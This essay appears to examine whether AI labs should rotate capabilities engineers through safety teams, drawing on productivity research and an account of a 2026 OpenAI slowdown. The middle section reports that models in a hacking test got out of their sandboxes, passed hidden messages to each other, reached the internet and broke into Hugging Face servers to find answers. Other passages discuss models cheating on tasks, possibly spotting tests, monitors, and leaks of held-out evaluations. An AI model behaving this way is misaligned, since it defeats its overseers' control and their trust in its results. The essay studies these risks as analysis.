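The largest benefit from variety comes from very repetitive work. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) analysed 598,393 tasks by 111 people who processed home loans at a Japanese bank. The work had 17 stages, such as entering data from a form, and the average task took less than three minutes. A computer assigned the tasks, so managers were not giving the most varied work to the best people.

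Within a day, people gained more speed from repeating one task than from switching between tasks, but over many days variety helped. After 10,000 tasks, the researchers' model predicts that someone who divided the work among four stages would be 23% faster than someone who did only one. Part of the benefit came from practice at switching, and less boredom may explain some of the rest.

Staats and Gino explicitly exclude knowledge work, such as that of scientists, so the 23% tells a frontier lab almost nothing. (Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 over data problems in other papers. She denies wrongdoing.)

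Software maintenance is closer to Ruth's job. *A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) studied 88 people who completed 5,711 maintenance tasks at a company that supports other firms' software. Specialisation made people more productive and too much variety slowed their learning, but a balance of the two produced the best results. Groups also suffered more from losing a colleague's varied experience than from losing specialised experience, so a rotated engineer who resigned might be especially hard to replace.

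*Essays on Operational Productivity and Customer Satisfaction in Offshore Software Projects* (Narayanan, 2007) gives an earlier estimate of what the balance might look like, based on 12,503 bugs handled by 193 engineers. Narayanan measured how concentrated each engineer's experience was by squaring the share of bugs from each part of the software and adding the squares. An engineer who has worked on only one part scores 1, and one who has divided the work evenly between two parts scores 0.5. His estimates imply that engineers fixed bugs fastest at a score of about 0.5.

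If we count months instead of bugs, Ruth would score 0.85 with three months away in every 36. She would still be highly specialised, so a rotation of that length is unlikely to give her too much variety. But moving to alignment research is a bigger change than moving between the parts in Narayanan's data, which all belonged to one large system and where engineers used the same language and tools throughout.

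New work slowed the engineers Narayanan studied at first, though it slowed experienced engineers less. Teams also fixed bugs more slowly when a larger share of their members were newcomers. Departures had no clear effect, perhaps because people gave notice and colleagues had time to prepare. A lab can prepare for a planned rotation in the same way. The number of days an engineer had spent in formal training had no significant effect, which is more worrying for the annual course. Managers told Narayanan that the training was generic and that people learnt what mattered while working.

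### Evidence from research staff

*Mobility of R&D Workers and Technological Performance* (Aoshima, 2008), the study most relevant to researchers, is less encouraging. It surveyed 718 Japanese semiconductor engineers, about 15% of whom had doctorates. Engineers who had worked in more departments of their company had fewer patents and papers, even allowing for length of service. The relationship was weaker among engineers who had spent most of their careers in R&D, and for their patents it was too small to distinguish from chance.

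Early moves seem to account for the difference. Among engineers who had changed departments, those who stayed longer in their first one later produced more patents and papers. Once Aoshima took this into account, the number of departments no longer mattered. Engineers may need time to build up expertise before they move, in which case a lab should rotate established researchers and leave its newest ones where they are. But companies may also have moved their weaker engineers early, and Aoshima could not tell which explanation was right.

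He also found that engineers who had moved often kept in touch with their old departments but did not rate colleagues elsewhere in the company as more important for solving problems. Ruth might likewise stay friendly with the alignment team without asking for its advice. But she would return after three months, while the engineers made career moves that often lasted years. Patents and papers also don't capture much of what an engineer contributes to a product.

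Japanese companies move engineers between departments partly so that the departments understand each other. In *Interfunctional Transfers of Engineers in Japan* (1998), Kusunoki and Numagami studied personnel records from one large manufacturer and suggest that transfers may help a company combine the work of different functions. They did not measure whether the engineers who moved produced more.

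The team that Ruth leaves may benefit, because her colleagues have to learn her work. Liu (2025), in *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, used records from 64,400 software teams on GitHub. Some had switched on a feature that assigns code reviews and problem reports automatically, which spread different kinds of work more evenly among their members. These teams produced 21% more code than similar teams without the feature, and their output was 4% better, measured by how many users marked a project as a favourite.

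Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and reviewers accepted a smaller share of what these teams submitted. Teams may also have adopted the feature just as they were becoming more active for other reasons. The study is a preliminary draft, and it concerns sharing work within a team rather than sending someone to another team. Still, it suggests that making Ruth's colleagues cover for her could have some lasting value.

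### Which companies rotate staff

*The Adoption of Job Rotation* (Eriksson and Ortega, 2003) used a 1999 survey of 1,605 Danish firms and found that about 20% rotated their hourly paid workers, but only 6% rotated salaried staff. Larger firms and firms that spent more on training were more likely to rotate staff. If rotation were clearly worthwhile for highly skilled staff, we might expect many firms to use it. The 6% figure may mean that rotation costs more when jobs take longer to learn, though the survey did not measure costs or output.

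The researchers tested three explanations for rotation: it teaches employees, it shows the employer what each person is good at, or it relieves boredom. They found limited support for employee learning and none for boredom, which the journal version, *The adoption of job rotation*, also rejects. Employer learning is interesting for a lab, even though the 2003 data did not favour it. In a theoretical model, Ortega finds that rotation is more profitable when a company knows less about its employees and about which activities will pay. A lab knows very little about which of its capabilities engineers would be good at safety work. Even a short rotation could show that Ruth is a talented evaluator and a poor auditor, which would help the lab choose her pause role.

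Comparisons between people who rotate and people who don't can easily mislead, because managers choose who moves. Eriksson and Ortega describe an American study, by Campion and colleagues, in which the better performers in a drug company's finance department rotated more. In Aoshima's data, managers may instead have moved the weaker performers. A frontier lab's choice of whom to rotate could by itself make the results look good or bad.

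### Falling behind competitors

If progress depended only on engineers' time, a lab that gave up 9.7% of its engineering work would fall about five weeks a year behind an otherwise identical rival. It would need about 54 more engineers to make up the difference, and engineers are scarce. Anyone who wants careful labs to stay at the front has reason to worry about this. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally rests on the same concern.

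The objection is much weaker against a small programme. With 50 engineers rotating, the same calculation gives a delay of three and a half days a year. Progress also depends on computing power, which a rotation doesn't reduce, so the real delay would probably be shorter in both cases. It could be longer if the lab rotated out the few people a major training run depended on, or if AI did most of the routine coding and the engineers mainly contributed judgement that nobody else could supply.

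Rotation might also make the lab's products better. Customers don't want a model that makes a program pass its tests without fixing the program. After three months of studying how models exploit mistakes in their training, Ruth may write practice tasks that are harder to cheat on. An engineer who has worked on evaluations may notice sooner that a disappointing result comes from a broken test.

These benefits are plausible, but none of the studies above measures them, and they would vary by team. Three months on evaluation would probably help Ruth's own work more than three months on filters for dangerous biology. If safety training makes capabilities engineers much more productive, it will also speed up AI development, which is a problem for people who support rotation because they think AI is advancing too fast.

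If every frontier lab ran the same programme, none would fall behind the others, although each would still lose some output. Labs could agree on a minimum, such as an annual drill and a small group of rotating staff. Without such an agreement, a lab that believes it is only a few weeks ahead of a reckless competitor could reasonably refuse to rotate everyone, but it would find it harder to justify refusing a programme that delayed it by a few days.

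### What a lab would have to measure

A lab could find out most of this from its own records. It already knows when people leave and return. To measure readjustment, it should record when a returning engineer can again take on difficult work without help, since the number of code changes she makes may recover earlier. Safety staff would need to record the hours they spend on visitors, including time spent correcting the visitors' work.

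The delay to the engineer's own team is the hardest loss to see. To estimate it, the lab could compare the team's missed deadlines and computing time lost to failed runs with those of similar teams that had nobody away. The lab should also follow people for at least a year after they return, and compare the rates at which they leave the company or transfer to safety with the rates for staff who never rotated.

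To measure the benefits of rotation, the lab could check whether the safety team was still using a visitor's work six months later. To look for benefits to its products, it could have reviewers count the practice tasks that a model could cheat on, and compare tasks written by engineers who had rotated with tasks written by engineers who had not. The reviewers would not be told which were which.

Choosing participants by lottery, as in the experiment with 40 volunteers, would prevent managers' choices from distorting the comparison. But an experiment of that size could not detect small effects on total output. If engineers' output typically varies by 40% around the average, comparing 20 people with 20 others would give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The lab would do better to measure each source of lost output separately and add up the losses, or to pool results over several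 years.

The lab would still have to decide how much a month of safety work is worth compared with a month of capabilities work. If it values them equally, rotating everyone reduces output by 7.2% on the earlier assumptions. If it values safety work nearly four times as much, the 0.9 months the safety team gains from each visit would make up for the 3.5 months the capabilities team loses, even if no emergency ever came.

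## Are frontier labs doing this?

In the summer of 2026, after some of its models had broken into another company's computers, OpenAI moved a large number of staff to security and safety work. This closely resembled the emergency redeployment in the proposals, but OpenAI doesn't mention a rotation programme in its accounts of the move. Much less information is available about the other labs.

### What would count as evidence

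The best evidence of a rotation programme would be a published description of how long participants stay, how many people have taken part and how many returned to their old jobs. INPO's account of the staff it borrows from the nuclear industry comes close to this.

An engineer's move from a capabilities team to a safety team is weaker evidence because it may be permanent. In that case, her old team has lost her and the lab has prepared nobody else for safety work. An internal residency, in which she spends some months learning a safety team's research, would count if she had a job to return to. Safety training for all technical staff would count as cross-training if people practised the work rather than just learned company policy.

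A lab's silence is only weak evidence that it doesn't rotate capabilities staff through safety teams. Labs publish safety test results because customers and governments want to see them, but hardly anyone asks which teams their engineers work on. Google has discussed Mission Control on its blog and in podcasts, and a lab with a similar programme might do the same to attract recruits. It might also keep the programme private, or let managers arrange rotations informally.

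### Labs other than OpenAI

Anthropic's documents show that it has thought about pauses and wants engineers on its safety teams. But it advertises permanent jobs, and the pause exercises it has since dropped from its policy would not have taught anyone safety research. An Anthropic engineer may still be able to spend three months with the alignment team if both managers agree, and outsiders wouldn't know.

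Google DeepMind offers its 75-minute safety course to the public. Its own capabilities staff could take it, but the course's existence isn't evidence that they do. The company also has the unusual advantage that its safety teams could copy the rules of Google's Mission Control instead of inventing their own. Nothing cited here shows whether they have.

The same is true of Meta and of leading Chinese labs such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, asserted in August 2026, without giving a source, that SpaceX, apparently meaning xAI, did not have a safety team. If he is right, xAI's engineers would have no safety team to visit, or to learn from in an emergency.

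Outsiders know more about OpenAI partly because it had a public accident and then had to explain its response, so the evidence here doesn't show that it prepares its staff better than its competitors do.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has often moved safety staff, but the moves were reorganisations, in which people get new managers or jobs with no set date for returning.

In May 2024 the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to the team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers into its wider research organisation.

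That summer OpenAI also moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to research on AI reasoning. The preparedness team works out how a model might cause a catastrophe, tests for the abilities it would need, and sets the thresholds for extra safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that two senior executives took over the preparedness work and that one of them later left the company. By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. Madry's move was the reverse of what the proposals call for, since he left a safety job for work that makes models more capable.

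Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, it was not a safety team in the sense used here. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left by August.

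In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research. It also reportedly broke up its preparedness team, though OpenAI denies disbanding it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the case for such a change, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, while specialists in biological and cyber risks who sit with the engineers can influence what they build.

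This argument for embedding is reasonable in ordinary times. Ruth would learn something about biological risk every week if a specialist sat next to her. But in an emergency, a lab that had scattered its specialists would have no established team for newcomers to join, and would first have to bring the mentors back together.

OpenAI has also moved resources quickly for commercial reasons. In the months before February 2026, it reorganised teams around ChatGPT and wound down some projects unrelated to language models. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports, citing people close to the company, that researchers in other areas often had requests for resources refused or received too little to test their ideas. So OpenAI's managers can redirect a research organisation when they want to. This supports the LessWrong commenter's point that software companies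 reorganise all the time, although some senior staff left over this reorganisation, even though the work they objected to was familiar.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its servers while taking a test of hacking skill, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

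In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Many copies of the model took the test at once, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). The copies were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. The copies found ways to use this service to leave each other messages and send requests to the internet. Some of them searched for the answers on other companies' systems. Between 10 and 13 July, they used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

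OpenAI's security team noticed strange activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. An internal team had already seen one copy using the message board and getting onto the internet in late May. In early July the copies' activity crashed the shared service, and the security team rebuilt it. The people in charge of that repair did not know how significant the messages were, so OpenAI restarted its tests, and the copies built a new message board.

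### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored more limited code execution, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, as it explained on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work also continued.

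The intrusion was only part of the reason. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI therefore paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Constantin, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, 2026). Axios reported that this may have been the first time a frontier lab committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

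This pause was much smaller than the ones LessWrong commenters imagined, in which most of a lab's capabilities researchers would be idle and looking for something to do. At OpenAI, many capabilities researchers still had their usual work.

### Who moved, and how many

OpenAI's post of 18 August mentions "substantial engineering work" but no staff transfers. The same day, TIME published an interview with Sam Altman, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), with a summary saying that the company had shifted resources towards safety. As quoted by thezvi, Altman said that "a lot" of computing power had gone to alignment research and new monitoring systems. *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, a summary of the interview in the newsletter The Deep View, adds that researchers moved too.

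OpenAI confirmed on 26 August that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". It did not give a number.

In early September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that the company had put 25% of its production engineers to work on securing itself (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He didn't define "production engineers", but the term usually means people who keep a company's products and servers running, so the 25% isn't a share of the people who train models.

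OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint that involved more than 250 people from its security and research teams and its applied teams, which turn models into products. Managers told staff that the sprint came before everything except critical business operations. Brockman described the engineers' assignment in similar terms, so he may have been talking about the same effort.

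| Who or what moved | How many | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Production engineers | 25% of them | Securing OpenAI's own systems |
| Security, research and applied staff, in a sprint | More than 250 | Finding and fixing security flaws |
| Staff redirected during the slowdown | Undisclosed | Security, safety and alignment |
| Computing power | "A lot" | Alignment research and monitoring |

The rows may overlap, so we can't add them up. None of these accounts specifies how long anyone's assignment lasted, how many people went to alignment rather than security, or how many of the 250 came from research. The last number matters most for judging whether capabilities staff can switch. The description fits five researchers and 245 security engineers as well as it fits an even split.

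### Mostly security engineering

Judging by OpenAI's lists of the work, most of the redirected staff could have started with little retraining. They had to isolate programs that run model-written code, cut risky work off from the internet, remove shared services that an attacker could exploit, and take away access that people and programs didn't need. An infrastructure engineer already knows how these systems fit together, so she would need a security specialist's advice about how attackers think, but not a fellowship.

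The sprint also shows how a lab can avoid much of the retraining. Staff first made an inventory of OpenAI's systems and collected the known flaws in one list. AI agents then looked for more flaws and worked out which team owned the affected software, so that people who knew the software could fix it. In this arrangement Ruth would stay on her team and repair her own reinforcement-learning code, without having to learn a new codebase or find out whom to ask.

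OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. That is impressive for a group of 250 engineers, though OpenAI already knew about some of the flaws, and those may have needed only someone's attention. It had to roll back only 0.53% of the fixes. AI agents wrote all the fixes, while people set priorities and reviewed important changes, so we can't judge from these results how well the engineers would have done by themselves.

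At first, people had to track down the team responsible for each issue by hand. After OpenAI converted its records into a form the agents could use, teams accepted about 91% of the issues sent to them. The agents' reports also needed sorting, since 37% of the findings duplicated others. A lab could do this preparation before any emergency, and it would take far less of its engineers' time than a rotation.

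The monitoring work was probably a little less familiar. OpenAI built a system in which simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. An engineer could build the pipeline without knowing much about safety, but someone experienced in interpreting what models do would have to decide what counts as suspicious and check whether the detectors miss it.

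### The alignment work

Some of the response was alignment research, including work close to Ruth's job. OpenAI concluded that its models had gone so far partly because they rarely gave up. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the copies discussed on the message board. OpenAI's researchers therefore began building practice tasks that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for help or stopping.

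Ruth could write such tasks within days. She would take a task she had already built, remove the file the model needs, and give the model a high score for reporting that the file is missing instead of searching other people's servers for it. OpenAI was also building practice tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from other AI agents that lack proper authority. Building those tasks is also mainly reinforcement-learning engineering.

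She would find it harder to know whether the training had worked. OpenAI put models in simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left tempting targets nearby. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised that it was in a test, or learnt to avoid only this kind of cheating. An experienced alignment researcher would want to test it on temptations that look quite different, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they held back five of their invented mistakes.

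The investigation needed even more judgement. OpenAI's researchers searched past training records for when the models began to cheat in complicated ways and to message each other. They suspect the messaging grew out of training in which copies were allowed to work together. Reaching a conclusion like that requires considering several explanations and finding evidence that distinguishes between them. An engineer would struggle with this work in her first week but would learn it in a long rotation.

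More people might not have helped with all of this. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new secure computing environments before other work, which suggests that some of that work had also been waiting for them. An engineer who joined the alignment team in early August might have had nowhere to run an experiment. The infrastructure staff building the environments may have done more for alignment research that month than anyone who joined the alignment team.

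### Would earlier training have made a difference?

Suppose Ruth had worked at OpenAI and served on the alignment team from 20 July, when the company linked its models to the intrusion, until 28 August, when it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run. She would have spent 30 working days on the team.

Under the earlier assumptions, an engineer with no preparation takes three months to reach normal output and needs 20% of a mentor's time. Ruth would have done about seven days' worth of normal work and taken six days of her mentor's time, so the team would have gained roughly one day.

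If a rotation had cut her ramp-up to one month and her mentor's time to 5%, she would have done 19.5 days of work and taken up 1.5 days of her mentor's time, a net gain of 18 days for the team.

| | Ruth's output | Mentor's time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 7 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Earlier rotation | 19.5 days | 1.5 days | 18 days |

The difference is so large because the period is short. An untrained engineer spends nearly all of a six-week emergency learning and is just becoming useful when it ends. In the two-week halt alone, she would have done less than one day's work and her mentor would have lost two days, so the team would have got more done without her.

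This is a good argument for training the people who would do alignment research in a short pause. It doesn't apply to an engineer who fixes security flaws in her own software, since she needs almost no time to get up to speed. If most of OpenAI's redirected staff did that kind of work, a rotation programme would have made little difference to the slowdown as a whole.

Rotation might have made more difference in May, when a team saw the unauthorised messages almost two months before OpenAI understood the problem. We don't know what the team made of them. Someone who had spent time auditing models might have realised that copies meant to be working separately were cooperating, and told a safety team. But the team may have understood the danger and found nobody who would act on it, and three months on an alignment team would not have solved that. OpenAI's own remedy is clearer rules about when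 staff should raise a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

### Researchers on call

OpenAI gave its research staff a regular safety duty that summer. Its new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever the model is doing.

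A researcher who gets such an alert has to read through a model's reasoning and actions and decide whether they are dangerous, which is a small version of what an auditor does. She will get better at this with practice while staying in her own job. OpenAI treats the arrangement as a safeguard rather than as training, but it could teach a good deal to people who would never volunteer for a rotation.

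Researchers could also practice for this duty with a short drill like Google's. A lab could save records of past alarms, both true and false, and give each researcher on call a few to judge under a time limit. Without practice, people under pressure might dismiss a true alarm, or stop so many harmless runs that colleagues lose patience with the system. An OpenAI employee who goes by the pseudonym Roon, quoted by thezvi, warned that people who keep seeing false or minor alarms eventually stop looking.

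### Did staff go along with it?

A month before OpenAI's slowdown, many capabilities staff publicly asked for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, although the LessWrong post on employee incentives predicted they would resist a pause. The letter called on the US government to back an international attempt to control how fast AI development becomes automated.

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed it, according to The Deep View. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* puts the total at more than 1,300 and lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, added his own statement.

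These are the senior technical people who the LessWrong author feared would lead a revolt. It would be hard for Pachocki to rally colleagues against a slowdown he had publicly asked for. But the signatories wanted governments to help everyone slow down together. A signatory might still object if her own company paused while its rivals carried on, and signing the letter didn't commit anyone to changing jobs.

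OpenAI's slowdown was only a mild test of loyalty. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Nobody had to accept that the company might stop for good. Staff could also see that OpenAI needed the repairs to carry on, since it could hardly keep training models that broke out of their sandboxes. Like the companies that reorganised for COVID-19, OpenAI stood to lose a great deal if it did nothing, so we can't infer from its speed how fast a lab would respond to a danger that threatened the public but not its business.

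Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Their departures would have made it harder to move many staff to safety research.

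### The autumn

The slowdown was brief. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, after putting new security and safety requirements in place. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Only some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI launched Astra within days.

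We don't know whether the redirected staff then went back to their old jobs, which matters for what OpenAI gained. If they did, OpenAI now has several hundred people with recent experience of urgent security work whom it could call on again. If many stayed, the move was closer to a permanent transfer. One reason to think they went back is that the runs had restarted and needed their engineers. But OpenAI said that it would keep the same urgency after the sprint and was turning the sprint into a continuous operation, which presumably needs some permanent staff.

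Altman told employees on 11 September that OpenAI was open to slowing down further if other leading labs did too, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). A joint slowdown would probably last longer than the one in August and free more capabilities staff. Labs would also have more notice, because they would have to negotiate the slowdown first, and they could use the weeks of negotiation to start training people.

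On 2 November OpenAI announced that it was preparing another security sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's own teams, using its models to attack its systems. If sprints become regular and the same engineers take part, they will work much like refreshers that keep a skill from fading. An engineer who did one in the summer and another in the winter would not have gone much more than six months without practice. In his post *The Defender's Window*, Brockman recommends something similar to other companies, suggesting that they rehearse attacks around a table and set aside weeks for staff to build new defensive tools.

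All of this practice is in security. It would prepare OpenAI well for another intrusion or for a pause over stolen models, but it would help much less if the company found that a model was deceiving its overseers and had to work out why.

OpenAI had tried a smaller sprint before the crisis. Brockman told Stratechery that early in 2026 the company expected models with strong hacking skills to arrive, so it assigned some of its best engineers to design a more secure sandbox from scratch. They built one, but OpenAI did not fully commit to security until after July. When the interviewer asked why it had waited, Brockman said its models would have been much less useful for finding flaws even a couple of months earlier, though he accepted that defenders had lost time. A lab that plans to move staff only in an emergency can also act too late, because the emergency may already be under way before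 anyone recognises it.

### Anthropic's case for not pausing

That August, four days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios reports that Anthropic maintained those safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that had forced OpenAI to stop.

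If Anthropic is right, a lab is better off spending its engineers' time on safeguards than on rehearsing for a pause. Good monitoring protects every training run, whereas a rotation programme helps mainly in an emergency that may never come. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. It found that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had taken this less demanding precaution in June, it might have avoided the two-week halt.

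Anthropic also had safety problems that summer. Its models got into systems without permission during tests, though they did so because somebody had connected them to the internet by mistake, not because they had broken out of a sandbox. Mowshowitz notes that, according to Anthropic's risk report, the company had to redo part of the training of its Mythos model after a serious alignment mistake. Somebody had to diagnose that mistake, so Anthropic too has had to interrupt capabilities work for a safety problem, without calling it a pause. A speaker quoted by SmarterX guessed that other labs, particularly Anthropic, were slowing down without announcing it. He offered no evidence, but a lab could move 50 engineers for a month without anyone outside noticing.

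Anthropic's argument also depends on people following the safeguards, and many of those people work on capabilities. An engineer who sets up a test has to make sure it is cut off from the internet, recognise when a model has found a way round a restriction, and know whom to tell. Even a lab that never expects to pause therefore has a reason to teach capabilities staff some safety work, though a short course and regular drills would probably be enough.

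## Could rotation weaken safety teams?

Rotation could damage a safety team even if it didn't reduce the lab's output. A capabilities staff member on rotation might judge a model leniently because their own colleagues built it, or return to those colleagues knowing what is in a secret test.

### Judging your own colleagues

Suppose Ruth spends her rotation on the evaluation team, which has to decide whether the lab's newest model is too dangerous to release. Her usual team trained the model, and she will be working with them again in a few weeks. The manager who decides on her promotion will know what she said. Even if nobody pressures her, she could weaken the evaluation by accepting an innocent explanation for a worrying result a little sooner than she otherwise would.

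People in a similar position do become lenient. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, and found that the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving. It found no sign that they had inflated their ratings of other companies.

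But a future job can also make people stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) covers 336 lawyers at the US financial regulator and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results suggest that the prospect of a job at a private law firm led the lawyers to pursue cases harder, to show how good they were. This is less likely to help at a lab, because Ruth already has the job she is going back to, and her manager may not be impressed that she delayed the team's model.

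Bank examiners are a useful comparison because some US banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often, and the researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for banks. An examiner's employer can evidently affect ratings even when the examiner isn't about to change jobs. A lab's permanent evaluators already have this problem, because they work for the company whose model they are judging and may own shares in it, and rotation makes it worse.

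One remedy is a rule that nobody evaluates their own team's model. The credit analysts' behaviour supports this, because they were lenient only towards the companies they were about to join. However, a lab may have only one leading model at a time, and Ruth's reinforcement-learning software probably helped to train it. A rule covering everyone who had contributed to the model might exclude most of the capabilities staff.

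A better rule would let rotating staff contribute to safety evaluations without deciding the outcome. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the groups that evaluate AI companies from outside, describes how two American heart associations write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Ruth could similarly build tests and help explain failures, while permanent staff decided whether the model was safe.

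Bak-Coleman is criticizing AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether evaluators currently work for the company they are assessing, but none about recent jobs or pending offers. He points out that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, could answer "No" to that question even though its team for a recent assessment of Anthropic included someone in talks about a job there. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI also worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

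Most conflict-of-interest policies cover a longer period. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. A lab couldn't apply that rule to engineers who rotate every three years, because none of them would ever qualify as independent. It has to assume that they aren't independent and give them work for which independence matters less.

### How a secret test leaks

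A held-out evaluation is a test that a lab keeps from the people who train a model, so that they can't train the model to pass it. Rotation moves people who have seen such tests back to training models.

Suppose the evaluation team has a secret test with 100 situations that tempt a model to cheat, and the current model behaves well in 60% of them. In 80 of the situations, a file the model needs is missing. Ruth sees this during her rotation. When she goes back to writing practice tasks, she remembers how badly the model handled missing files and writes hundreds of tasks about them. She means well, since a model should report a missing file rather than fake its contents.

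After training, the model always reports missing files but is no more honest about anything else. Its score on the secret test rises from 60% to 92%. If missing files make up only a tenth of the temptations it meets in real use, its rate of good behaviour there rises only from 60% to 64%. The evaluators would greatly overestimate how much safer the model had become.

Ruth hasn't copied any of the test questions. She could also leak the test by choosing the dataset version she suspects will score best, or by telling a colleague what the evaluators usually look for. A lab that searches its training data for the test's text won't find these leaks, because they come from what an engineer remembers.

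The risk grows with the size of the programme. If a quarter of rotating engineers join the evaluation team, a programme for all 500 would put 125 former evaluators in capabilities teams within three years, compared with 12 or 13 for a programme of 50. This is awkward because evaluation is otherwise the safest choice for longer rotations.

A lab can limit what visitors see. METR (2026) describes sorting its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about the unreleased models it tests, and they refer to those models by codename. METR's own methods and tasks circulate more widely among its staff. METR designed these rules mainly to stop leaks through conversation and computer systems, but a lab could use similar ones to protect its tests from its own engineers.

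Ruth would then work on a practice version of the test, with the same software but different situations. A few permanent evaluators would keep the real version, run it themselves and report only the overall result. The lab would log everyone who opened the real version. When Ruth left, she would lose her access, and for some months she would not write practice tasks on the subjects she had tested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which sets out rules for outside assessors, already includes cool-off periods.

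Ruth would lose little under these limits, because she can learn to build a test and explain a failure using the practice version. During a pause, the lab could let newcomers see more, since nobody would be training a model on what they learnt. But the lab would need new tests before it resumed training.

The lab could also check for leaks by having permanent evaluators occasionally write new situations that test for the same danger. If a model did much better on the old situations than on equally difficult new ones, somebody probably trained it, knowingly or not, to pass the old ones.

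Some leakage happens without rotation. If capabilities engineers see a model's score every week and keep whichever changes raise it, they will gradually fit the model to the test without reading a question. A lab that allowed this would gain little from keeping Ruth away from the real version of the test.

### Safety research that makes models more useful

Ruth would also take methods back to her own team. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They conclude that safety research and capabilities research have no clear boundary between them. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed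 it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful.

The risk depends on what the visitor works on:

| Type of safety research | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability | 24% |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 13% |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Deliberately faulty models | 1% |

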